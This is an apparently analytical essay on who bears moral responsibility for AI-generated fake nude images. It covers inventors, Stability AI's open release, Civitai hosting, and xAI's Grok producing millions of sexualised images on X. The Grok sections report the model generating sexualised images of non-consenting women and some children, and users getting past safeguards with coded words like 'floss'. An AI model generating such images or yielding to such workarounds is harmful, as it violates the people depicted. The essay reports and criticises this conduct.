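Almost any inventor can foresee that someone will misuse a method somehow, but none can foresee that a particular man will use it on a particular girl's homecoming photograph. The prediction that people will use the method to make fake sexual images of real people falls between these two in specificity.

Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must be able to foresee a harm to be blamed for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it. She falls and breaks an arm. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think John is to blame for the broken arm only if he could expect an injury of exactly that kind. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think it is enough that he could expect somebody to get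 hurt.

For fake nudes, the relevant description of the harm is "fake sexual images of real people". "Some misuse" is too broad, because it is true of every tool and doesn't help anyone choose precautions. "This image of this person" is too narrow, because it would excuse nearly everyone except the user, and knowing the details would not change what people upstream ought to do. If a builder should keep sexual images out of its training data, it should do so whoever the victims are, just as a driver should slow down near a school without knowing which child might run out.

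The kind of harm foreseen still has to be fairly specific. Someone who foresaw only political disinformation did not foresee this harm, because the two call for different precautions. Labelling a picture as synthetic may stop it from misleading voters, but it does little for a girl whose classmates know the picture is fake and pass it round anyway.

What an inventor should foresee also depends on how general the method is. *UltraDiff* (2026) reproduces the author checklist from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The checklist treats deepfakes as a fair concern about work that improves generative models, but it does not require the inventor of a generic way to optimise neural networks to mention that people could use it to train deepfake models faster.

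A party that foresaw the kind of harm that occurred cannot use ignorance as an excuse, but foresight alone does not settle whether it is to blame, since even the maker of a photo editor can foresee that people will use it to make fake nudes.

### The pull of hindsight

Anyone who now asks what people should have known in 2014 already knows what happened next, and that knowledge can distort the answer. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this on 76 Stanford students with a recorded case about a drawbridge. A city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to guard against a winter flood that would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before any flood, and 24% of them would have hired the operator. The others heard almost identical evidence as a trial after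 a flood, and 57% of them held the city liable for not hiring one.

Warning people about the bias did not help. In one version of the trial, the judge reminded the students that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to consider how things might have turned out differently, but 56% still found against the city.

Hindsight may not account for the whole gap, because the students decided alone and people are more prompted to assign blame at a trial than at a planning hearing. But Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment in which professional judges also considered a harm more foreseeable, and found negligence more often, when they knew the outcome. *Hindsight bias and law*, a research review by Harley, Connolly and Bernstein, lists negligence among five areas of law that the bias affects.

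FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat Baruch Fischhoff's classic experiment on hindsight, published in 1975. One, with 890 participants, found a moderate effect, and two later ones failed. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but there is enough evidence of it to justify some care. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes this bias from the related error of assuming that people who cause accidents must have been careless.

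The best protection against hindsight is to rely on what people wrote at the time, though even that is easy to misread. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues explained how their generator is trained by comparing it to counterfeiters who improve until nobody can tell their money from real currency. After DeepNude, readers can mistake this comparison for a forecast.

### What people knew, year by year

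In 2014 it was well known that people doctored photographs. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, reports the view of the researchers Paris and Donovan that AI image generation is a more computationally intensive version of older editing tools. On that view, an inventor in 2014 could have reasoned that a good enough generator would produce the same kinds of fakes as editing software. But generators then were far from good enough, and more than two years later Goodfellow was still using real photographs to illustrate ideal output. The inventors of adversarial networks and of the first diffusion method could foresee some misuse, but to foresee fake nudes they would have had to guess correctly about years of technical progress.

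The inventors of pix2pix could have foreseen face-swapped videos more easily in 2016, because their method already turned one kind of picture into another. But those videos didn't appear on Reddit until a year later, so it was still reasonable for the inventors not to foresee them.

The face-swaps changed this within a few months. By the end of February 2018, the press had covered the videos and Reddit had banned the forum. The same year, the law professors Mary Anne Franks and Ari Waldman published an article on deepfakes called "Sex, Lies, and Videotape". A researcher who worked on generating realistic images of people after that could easily have learned about the harm. DeepNude, released in June 2019, widened the group of likely victims. Face-swapping had at first required hundreds of pictures of the target, which gave private people some protection, but DeepNude needed only one.

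By April 2022, before Stable Diffusion came out, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* included a warning that deepfakes disproportionately affect women. It cited Franks and Waldman's article and a 2021 talk at a computer-vision workshop, so the warning had reached the people building the technology from legal scholarship. *Semi-Parametric Neural Image Synthesis* (2022), from the same group, also cites both.

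Some researchers saw the danger mainly in other people's work. *Arbitrary-Scale Image Synthesis* (2022) describes adversarial networks as the main technology behind the rise of deepfakes. The paper says that its own method, which also uses these networks, "does not directly lend itself" to making fakes but could give malicious users an additional tool.

Even recent papers differ in the misuses they warn about. Two papers from May 2024 present faster ways to generate images. *Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs* (2024), which Jun-Yan Zhu of the pix2pix group co-wrote, names sexual harassment as a likely misuse. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024) mentions misinformation, fake profiles and bias but nothing sexual. By then, a lack of public information could not explain the omission. Estimates of who is harmed are now available too, including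 one cited by Hawkins and colleagues that 99% of sexual deepfakes target women and girls.

The table gives the date after which each party could no longer plausibly claim ignorance of this kind of harm.

| Role | When ignorance stopped being plausible | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor of an image-generation method | During 2018 | The face-swaps were public and legal scholars had written about them |
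| Inventor of a more general method | When others visibly apply it to images of people | Until then, the link to this harm is too indirect |
| Model builder | During 2018, for models that can depict people | A builder can also test what its own model produces |
| Distributor | From the start, for hosts of image models since 2022; for a particular model, when its name, tags or a complaint identify a real person | Hosts can read what uploaders write about their models |
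| Deployer | Never plausible for an undressing app; by 2019 for a general image service | The app's purpose is the harm; a general service can also see each request |
| User | Never plausible | He knows whose picture it is and what he is asking for |

The date from which inventors could have foreseen misuse is the least certain, because someone working on landscapes or medical scans had less reason to follow the news about deepfakes. DreamBooth clearly came after that date, because in 2022 anyone who published a way to put a particular subject into new pictures could have foreseen that people would use it on women they knew. LoRA, published in 2021 and tested on language models, came before it. Stability AI cannot plausibly claim ignorance, since it said in 2022 that it had filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.

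### Does someone have to choose not to know?

Suppose that in 2019 a researcher published a better way to generate images of people without ever thinking about fake nudes. She could have known about them but didn't. Whether she is to blame depends on what makes ignorance culpable.

Zimmerman sets a very high bar. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument, it runs roughly as follows:

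1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for being ignorant.
2. People cannot decide at will what to believe, so she is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from something she did or failed to do earlier, such as skipping a talk on misuse, and she is to blame for that.
3. She is to blame for skipping the talk only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, all things considered. If she did not know, the same questions arise about that ignorance, and so on.

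The search can end only at a point where she consciously did what she believed was wrong. Few people who act in ignorance ever made such a choice, so most ordinary blame for ignorant wrongdoing is mistaken. Zimmerman accepts this conclusion and returned to the subject in a 2022 book, which Robichaud reviewed in *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility* (2025).

Vargas sees a further difficulty in tracing blame back to an earlier choice, because the person often could not have foreseen where that choice would lead. A student who dropped an ethics course in 2012 had no idea that doing so would matter to DeepNude. In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Timpe (2018) argues that this is much less of a problem when we look more closely at what foresight requires. Dropping the course could count against the student if she needed to foresee only that she might later overlook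 some harm to someone, but not if she needed to foresee fake nudes.

George Sher rejects the "searchlight view", his name for the idea that people are responsible only for what they are aware of doing. In one example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A row at the school distracts her for hours, and she forgets the dog and later finds it unconscious. She didn't mean any harm or choose to forget, yet she seems blameworthy. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Who Knew?* sets out Sher's alternative. People can be responsible for a wrong they did not notice if they had evidence of it, missing that evidence fell below the standard that applied to them, and their own attitudes and dispositions explain why they missed it.

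The researcher of 2019 probably meets these conditions. The evidence was in the newspapers, and she failed to connect it with her work because she was absorbed in that work, not because of bad luck.

If DeepNude's maker sincerely believed that selling the app was permissible because somebody else would soon build one, he did not think he was doing wrong. Zimmerman's argument would then excuse him unless he had knowingly done wrong earlier. It is much more plausible that one of the argument's steps is false than that sincerely believing a bad excuse clears him of blame.

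The argument also gives people an incentive not to consider misuse. The latent diffusion group considered misuse and wrote down what it found, so it can't plead ignorance, but a group that never considered misuse can. On Sher's account, failing to consider misuse does not reduce the second group's responsibility.

Sher's account has a weakness too. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects that people who call someone like Alessandra "responsible" may mean several things, such as that she deserves punishment or that her friends should think less of her. Calling the researcher responsible is ambiguous in the same way. She does seem to owe an explanation and more care next time, but it is much less clear that she deserves the resentment due to someone who saw the danger and ignored it.

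Alexander Guerrero takes a position between the two. He holds that a person can be to blame for doing something she realises might well be wrong, even if she never concludes that it is. On this view, DeepNude's maker can be to blame if he had any real doubts. So can inventors who suspected that their work might do unjustified harm and did not look into it, which is probably more common than either deliberate wrongdoing or complete innocence.

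### Are scientists different?

Douglas (2003) argues in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* that scientists must take the same care as everyone else. Following Feinberg, she calls people reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one unknowingly but through their own fault. Someone who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer without thinking about how to control the fire is negligent if it spreads. Someone who sees the danger but doesn't care and lights the fire anyway is reckless.

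By these definitions, the 2019 researcher may have been negligent. The latent diffusion group saw the risk, so the remaining question about its conduct is whether the risk was reasonable given the benefits.

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that science needs complete freedom, and that society should release scientists from such duties. Douglas replies that a role can reduce a person's general duties only if someone else takes them over. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes because the justice system assigns other people to uncover them. Nobody has the corresponding job in research, and an outsider who took it on would need a say in every significant decision in the laboratory, which would destroy the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect. Knowledge also does not outweigh everything else, since nobody would let scientists test chemicals on children, however much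 they might learn.

A more modest reply is that scientists may have these duties but cannot see far enough ahead to fulfil them, at least in basic research. Douglas grants that nobody can be sure what a research programme will discover, which is one reason she thinks bans on research are very rarely justified. But she thinks it is often easier to say what a scientist should have foreseen than what an ordinary citizen should, because scientists work in close communities and constantly discuss the implications of their work. For example, before the first test of a plutonium bomb, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe worked out that it could not.

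Her example is weaker than it looks, because Bethe's question was about physics. Expertise in machine learning doesn't much help in predicting whether people will use an image generator to make fake nude images of their classmates. The reply is therefore strong for the inventors of 2014 and 2015, who would have had to predict both the technology and what people would want from it. It is very weak for the inventors of 2022, because people had already shown what they wanted by then.

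Douglas's later essay for general readers, *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* (Upworthy Science), limits the duty to uses that are "readily foreseeable" and says that the people who carry out the misuse are the most blameworthy. That limit fits the dates above well, but it gives scientists little help deciding how much time to spend on the question. In *The collective responsibilities of science*, Politi (2024) argues that individual scientists may have no guidance on how to rank their social responsibilities against the duty to produce knowledge, and that science can reconcile the two only collectively.

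### How well researchers look ahead

People who tried to look ahead have a better excuse for poor foresight. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer scientists, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas, at ten North American research universities. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had seen their own work have some. Yet none looked for such consequences unless a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it. Ten said they spent too little time considering them, and four said they spent none.

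Their reasons resemble the excuses in the deepfake papers. Some assumed that well-meant research would do little harm, or that their own work was too preliminary for anyone to misuse. Others relied on their university's ethics board, although US rules bar such boards from considering how research affects society at large. One who works on language technology said it was "extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong" before a system is in use.

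That may be true, but the interviews are weak evidence for it, because these researchers had seldom tried and the study didn't test how accurate they could be. It is also small, relies on self-reports, and includes only researchers whose work could lead to products for the public, so it can't show how far ahead an inventor of basic methods could see. Do and colleagues also quote a warning from Parvin and Pollock that the phrase "unintended consequences" lets people disown results that were perfectly foreseeable. Someone on the latent diffusion team may have expected fake nudes, even though nobody on the team intended them.

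Later studies suggest that AI researchers do worry about their field, at least in general terms. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the group disagreed about how soon it might happen. In a survey for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 46% of practitioners thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 83% of the public. Neither result shows that researchers can predict particular misuses of their own methods. Someone can think AI's effects are generally bad and still believe, like several of Do and colleagues' interviewees, that their own project is harmless.

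These habits make it harder to say what counts as negligence. Douglas notes that people often judge it by the standards of the community. If hardly anyone in computer science looks ahead, that standard would excuse the whole field. Sher avoids this result by basing the standard on what people can notice and what their moral duties require them to notice, whatever their colleagues do. Computer scientists do seem able to notice potential harms. One of Do and colleagues' interviewees recalled proposing a project at the start of a PhD, and the supervisor rejected it because it could have harmful uses.

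## What are model builders, distributors and deployers each answerable for?

By 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out, nobody who built, hosted or sold an image generator could plausibly claim not to have foreseen that people might use it to make fake nudes. How responsible they are therefore depends mostly on what they controlled, how difficult or expensive it would have been for them to prevent the harm, and what they gained by not preventing it.

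### What builders train on

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than 5 billion captioned images that the nonprofit LAION collected from the web. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a report for the Stanford Internet Observatory, showed that some of the images were of child sexual abuse.

The Stanford researchers used hashing, which turns a picture into a short digital fingerprint that software can compare with those of known abuse images. They checked only part of the dataset, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), and hashing cannot detect an abuse image that nobody has catalogued. They still found more than 3,000 suspected images, about a third of them confirmed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being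 ‘Cleaned’*.

LAION took the dataset offline for a safety review and put it back in 2024 with thousands of links removed. The Stanford group had also asked everyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or get help cleaning it. Neither step could change the copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

Three thousand images in 5 billion is less than one in a million, so no one could have expected a human reviewer to notice them. But software could have found them, and large platforms had been matching image fingerprints against those of known abuse images for more than a decade. LAION and Stability AI both skipped a check that would have cost little compared with training the model, and they are answerable for skipping it whether or not this changed what the model could generate.

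The 3,000 illegal pictures in the training data may not have changed much. A generator that has separately learned what children and naked adults look like can probably combine the two. An earlier report, Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn's *Generative ML and CSAM*, describes how advances in making realistic adult content with open models also helped people make abuse images of children. If so, the ordinary pornography in the training data mattered more than the illegal pictures; for adult victims, it was the only part of the data that mattered.

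Fortune (2023) reported that Google trained its image generator Imagen on a LAION dataset and decided in 2022 not to release it, after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data. OpenAI said it did not use LAION's data and had trained its models to refuse sexual requests involving minors. Comparing Stability AI with Google is a little unfair to Stability AI, since Google had plenty of other products and could more easily wait. But the audit shows that a builder who examined this kind of data in 2022 could find the problem.

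### Giving the model away

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's weights in August 2022. The official software came with a filter for sexual images, which users could switch off, and a licence that forbade using the model to harass people or exploit minors. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, told The Verge a few weeks later that "it's peoples' responsibility as to whether they are ethical, moral, and legal" in using the technology. He expected bad uses to be a very small percentage.

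Mostaque was right that users are responsible for what they make, but the company's critics were asking about the company's responsibility. A small percentage of users can also be many people. If one in a thousand of Stable Diffusion's later 5 million monthly downloads had gone to someone who wanted to make a fake nude image of a classmate, that would be 5,000 people a month.

The alternative was to keep the model on the company's own servers and offer it as a service. A company that does this can refuse requests, ban customers, and tighten its filter the day after someone finds a way round it. It also has to pay for moderation for as long as the service runs, and it sees everything its customers make. Open weights have real benefits, because they let people work privately, study the model and adapt it to purposes the builder never considered. Gupta (2024) describes how the tools for running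 and fine-tuning such models became one-click programs for anyone with a laptop, which helped hobbyists and abusers equally.

A builder who publishes a model's weights chooses to give up later control over its use, and so should take more care before release. A filter that users can switch off offers very little protection. Removing nude images from the training data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2, protects better, because users then have to fine-tune the model to restore its ability to generate nudity. But people already had the earlier version by then, so Stability AI should have filtered the data before the first release.

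The company did not charge for the weights, but it profited from the release. Two months later it announced that it had raised $101 million from investors, who were presumably attracted by the number of people using its model.

### What a release adds

Defenders of open release often argue that a new model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a version of this test that compares an open model with closed models and older technology, and asks how well existing defences would cope with any added risk.

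This question is sensible because if abusers can already get the same pictures just as easily, withholding a model deprives honest users and protects nobody. The 2022 release of Stable Diffusion does worse on this test than its defenders might expect. Before it, a man who wanted a fake nude of a colleague could learn Photoshop, find a copy of DeepNude, or try to get a request past the filters of a closed service. Afterwards he could run a far better generator privately at home, and soon he could fine-tune it to draw her in any pose. Hobbyists went on to share tens of thousands of models of real people, built on this release and its successors.

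The marginal-risk test works much less well once many builders use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing tools lead to 1,000 victims a year, and that each new open model makes abuse slightly easier, adding 5%. The first builder adds 50 victims and calls the marginal risk small. The second measures from the new baseline of 1,050 and adds about 53. After ten releases there are 1,629 victims a year, though no builder has added more than 78. Every builder passes the test, the later ones partly because earlier releases raised the baseline.

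If the models are interchangeable, the first builder to release adds all the harm and later builders add none, although they all did the same thing. A builder who expects to be first can also argue that a rival is about to publish. This is the argument from replaceability again, and the builder must likewise say when the rival would publish and give evidence for it.

A better comparison is between the model as released and the same model released with more care. It shows how much of the harm done with the model the builder could have prevented with reasonable effort, and that amount doesn't shrink as competitors multiply. A builder who trains on unfiltered pornography in 2026 therefore owes an explanation even if twenty other models have the same capabilities. This comparison at least keeps the argument on the builder's own decision, though it doesn't settle how much care is reasonable, and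 a filter that twenty rival models lack may spare very few victims.

### The men who kept the face-swapper running

Many distributors reason in the same way about their own work. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven men who developed, moderated or used an open-source program for making deepfakes. The program descended from the face-swapping code that an anonymous user had posted on Reddit.

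Its leaders did not want people to use it for nonconsensual pornography. They said so prominently on the project's page, and they banned anyone who asked for help making pornography, because they could not check consent. They also discussed a filter to block pornographic output but decided against it.

One reason was the project's licence, the GNU General Public License, which guarantees the right to run a program for any purpose, known in the free-software movement as Freedom 0. The leaders felt bound by this. "There is no takesies-backsies," as one contributor put it. But the current leaders had applied the licence themselves when they rewrote the code. And although it stops them from forbidding a use, they can still ship a filter, which other people are free to remove.

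Their second reason was that someone would remove the filter at once, so there was no point in adding one. Another interviewee gave the best reply. He said that people who want to make such pornography mostly aren't interested in how the software works, and that a built-in restriction "would stop a lot of people already", though not the very good programmers. One leader had a subtler worry, that a filter would drive users to a copy of the program whose community had no ethical rules at all. This could happen, but anyone looking for that kind of community could already join one, because a rival project linked to a pornography site and gave technical support on its forum.

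The third reason was inevitability. "This genie's out of the bottle," one man said. A leader thought the software had probably been used to try to influence an election. He said that the people responsible would otherwise have used another app, and that deepfakes were coming whether or not he took part. He may have been right about his own contribution, but Widder and colleagues observe that everyone in the field can say that others would carry on without them, which makes stopping feel impossible to all of them.

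When the program crashed, it could send its developers a log, and a project leader sometimes learned from these logs that people were using it for pornography. He tried not to read that part. "The crash report is useful for me," he said, because it helped him improve the software. He granted that one could argue he should ban those users. His conduct is harder to excuse than any of these arguments, because he was a distributor who had evidence of possible misuse, benefited from it, and chose to look away when no licence required him to do so.

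These eleven people all came from one project, which the researchers approached because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, so the average deepfake developer is probably less scrupulous. The project's leaders deserve some credit for the norms they enforced, because being refused help is a real setback for a beginner. But they refused only people who openly said what they wanted.

### What hosting sites can do

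The project's leaders became stricter partly because other companies put pressure on them. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosted the code, had put it behind a login wall. To get the wall removed, a leader deleted pornographic images from old discussion threads and adopted a code of conduct. GitHub's policy improved the project's conduct with very little effort from GitHub, but it did not change what the software could do. The leaders also complained, with some justification, that the rival which openly catered to pornography had not faced the same treatment.

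Sites that host image models have had similar results. Civitai, where Hawkins and colleagues found most of their models of celebrities, long allowed people to upload a model of a real person if nobody used it on the site for sexual pictures. The rule restricted how people used the models, which Civitai could not see after they were downloaded, instead of restricting the uploads, which it could check by their names, tags and sample images.

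In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people. Two months later the journalist Emanuel Maiberg reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. The ban still had some effect, since it made the models harder to find and 5,000 is a small part of what Civitai had hosted. It would have achieved much more in 2022, before people had copies to re-upload.

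When a host removes a model of a named woman, the owner loses some traffic and a few people lose the means to make a parody. These losses are small, so a host that leaves such a model up after the woman complains is much more to blame than one that merely stores a general model like Stable Diffusion, which people use for thousands of other things. A host that has had no complaint about a particular model but has a whole category called "Celebrity" falls between the two, because it knows what it is hosting without a complaint from each woman.

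### Grok on X

Builders and distributors can usually say that someone else ran the model. xAI could not say this about Grok because it both built and ran the model. The pictures appeared on X, which belonged to the same group of companies. Most of the timeline comes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) and *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European nonprofit AI Forensics.

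| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | The @Grok account, which answers users publicly on X, starts to generate images and then to edit them |
| July 2025 | A new model, Grok Imagine, preserves faces better when it edits a photograph |
| August 2025 | xAI adds a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own site |
| 23–24 December 2025 | X puts an "Edit Image" button on pictures, including other people's |
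| 28 December | The companies, by their own account, learn of the abuse; @Grok apologises for a sexualised image of two young girls |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 8–9 January 2026 | X restricts image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers |
| 14 January | X says Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing |

In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from @Grok between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked some of the results by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

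The Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of 3 million is higher because it also counts men and children and covers eleven days. Its researchers sampled 20,000 images and classed 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. They then scaled these counts up to the full 4.6 million images. With only 101 images of children in the sample, sampling error alone could put the true number of such images between about 19,000 and 28,000.

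Both counts include pictures of people in swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the centre did not look at the original photographs or the prompts and could not tell who had consented, so some of the 3 million may be people's pictures of themselves. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and it counts sexualised images, which are not necessarily illegal. Still, AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning @Grok in its sample were replies to somebody else's post, so a large share of the pictures must have been of people who had not asked for them.

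### What xAI and X said, and what they had done

Musk said on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". The companies likewise told the Canadian regulator that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The regulator disagreed, reasoning that although users supply the prompt and the photograph, the companies collect both and turn them into a picture with a tool that they developed, host and make money from.

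The companies also said that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with innocent-sounding words such as "floss". AI Forensics found that simple requests worked without such tricks. Both accounts may be true of some requests, but coded words could hardly explain millions of images. According to Indicator, Grok accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor, which even a simple filter could catch.

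xAI had thought about misuse before launch. Its privacy assessment mentioned that people might generate realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. But it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk, and it did not assess the @Grok account separately, on the ground that the account merely gave access to existing functions. X's annual risk reports to the European Union named generative AI as a source of risk and, as Vergnolle found, never mentioned Grok. So the riskiest feature, a bot that would edit a stranger's photograph and publish the result under her own post, seems to have fallen between two companies with one owner.

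The Canadian regulator concluded that the companies could have built a safer tool at comparable cost and with comparable benefits by including robust safeguards from the start. The best evidence for this is how quickly @Grok's images changed once the companies tried to make it safer. In AI Forensics' samples, about half of the images showed people in minimal clothing at the end of December, and under 10% did by mid-January. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025.

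As for profit, X's head of product announced on 6 January that the site had just recorded its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. Two days later X restricted the feature to subscribers. AI Forensics says that X "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". That is fair, but the restriction also greatly reduced the number of images, and paying customers are easier to identify.

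Before 28 December the companies were at least negligent, because they had named the danger and then underrated it. From 28 December they knew that Grok was making such images, including some of children, and they left the feature running for more than ten days before they introduced the main technical restrictions. They removed some pictures and suspended some users in the meantime, but they could have switched the feature off, and leaving it on was reckless by Feinberg's definition.

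The January measures did not end the problem. Euronews (2026) reported that AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that most depicted nudity or sexual activity. Reuters later found that Grok would make sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, an investigation found Grok still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

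Regulators have reached few conclusions. The Canadian office found in June 2026 that both companies had broken privacy law and had not shown that their new safeguards worked. Reuters' *Musk’s Grok accused of violating Canadian privacy laws on deepfakes* (2026) explains that the office cannot fine them or order changes. In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which covers X but not xAI, was still open in October without findings. The European Commission's investigation was unresolved in early December.

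### How a nudify service differs

xAI can at least say that Grok has a great many good uses and that its terms forbade pornographic likenesses of real people. A nudify service can say neither. Its customers may in principle upload pictures of themselves, but no business of this kind depends on that. Nor can it protect the women in the photographs by adding a better filter, because a filter that worked would leave it with almost nothing to sell. The only adequate precaution is to close, and since every sale is a sale of the wrong itself, what the owner would lose by closing does not count as a reason to stay open.

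The owner of a nudify service is therefore more to blame for each picture than xAI was in December 2025. But xAI is probably responsible for more harm. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that earlier nudifying tools had never been as widely distributed or as easy to use as Grok. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake pornography, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, and Grok produced more edited photographs than that in an average morning. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because a video takes more work than an edited photograph.

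A company can also drift from one kind to the other. If it advertises a "spicy" mode for its general chatbot, sees what people use it for and then charges for access, it has moved some way towards the nudify service, whatever its terms of use forbid.

### What the user's guilt leaves for the others

The user is the principal wrongdoer in nearly all these cases, but the others have to answer for their own decisions. The user decided to target one woman or a few, while Stability AI decided what millions of people could do at home. Civitai decided which models to list, and xAI decided how its servers would handle anyone's request to undress a stranger in a picture.

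Builders, distributors and deployers can also do things for the victim that the user often can't or won't. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) classifies responses to harm from AI supply chains under the four headings in its title, and the roles differ in which they can offer. A builder of open weights can offer little except prevention, and only in advance. A host can take a model down when a woman reports it. A deployer can block further requests about her, delete the pictures and tell the police who asked for them. As of 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still public on X, according to Holyrood. X owed it to those children to remove the images faster, even if the users deserve all the blame.

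For a typical picture, the user is most to blame, followed closely by the operator of a nudify service. Next is a general deployer that knows of the abuse and leaves the feature on. A host that keeps a model of a named woman online after she complains is about as blameworthy as that deployer. The host is less directly involved in making the picture, but the model has fewer innocent uses than a chatbot. A builder that released open weights without taking affordable precautions ranks lower because it couldn't see or refuse requests, though it chose to be in that position. Anyone in the chain who took reasonable care does not deserve blame but may still owe victims some help.

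This order has exceptions. Many users are schoolchildren. A 13-year-old boy who uses an app he saw advertised to make a fake nude of a classmate has done something seriously wrong, but he understands it less well than the adults who built the app and took his money, and they are more to blame than he is. A builder can also be more to blame than most deployers. Someone who fine-tunes a model on pictures of one girl to share it with people who want to make abusive images of her has built a tool as single-purpose as DeepNude and has also chosen the victim.

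A careful deployer can be less responsible for a harm than a careless builder. Suppose a small firm offers an image editor based on an open model. The firm blocks sexual requests about real people and acts on every complaint, but a determined user still gets a fake nude out of the editor with a trick nobody had seen before. The firm did what it could. If the trick worked only because the builder had trained the model on pornography that it could easily have removed, the builder has more to answer for than the firm, even though it never dealt with the user.

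## Does responsibility shrink when many people share it?

A user, an app company and a model builder can all be to blame for the same fake nude. Each is not necessarily less to blame than someone who did everything alone, because blame may not divide the way a bill does among friends. If it did, a researcher who wrote one of the many papers behind an image generator would bear almost no responsibility.

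### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson pointed out that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or by blaming everyone together, and Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask about each official separately, looking at whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

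In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argued that these questions identify more responsible people than we tend to expect. An oil executive who should have expected some crews under time pressure to skip safety checks can't plead ignorance just because he didn't know which crew would do it. An official also can't excuse himself by saying that someone else would have done the same. If that excuse worked for one official, it would work for all of them, and nobody would be responsible for what they did together.

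But Thompson also found a limit, because the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis can far exceed what the individual mistakes seem to account for. He proposes making particular people responsible for monitoring how an organisation is set up, so that there is someone to blame the next time a bad structure causes harm. Such a person could have helped xAI and X, since neither company had assessed the risks of the @Grok account separately.

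The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in a 1994 article, which Weckert (2007) reprinted in the anthology *Computer Ethics*. She described it as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are that people treat bugs as a natural hazard of software, for which nobody has to answer, that they blame the computer itself, and that companies claim the rights of owning software while neglecting the responsibilities.

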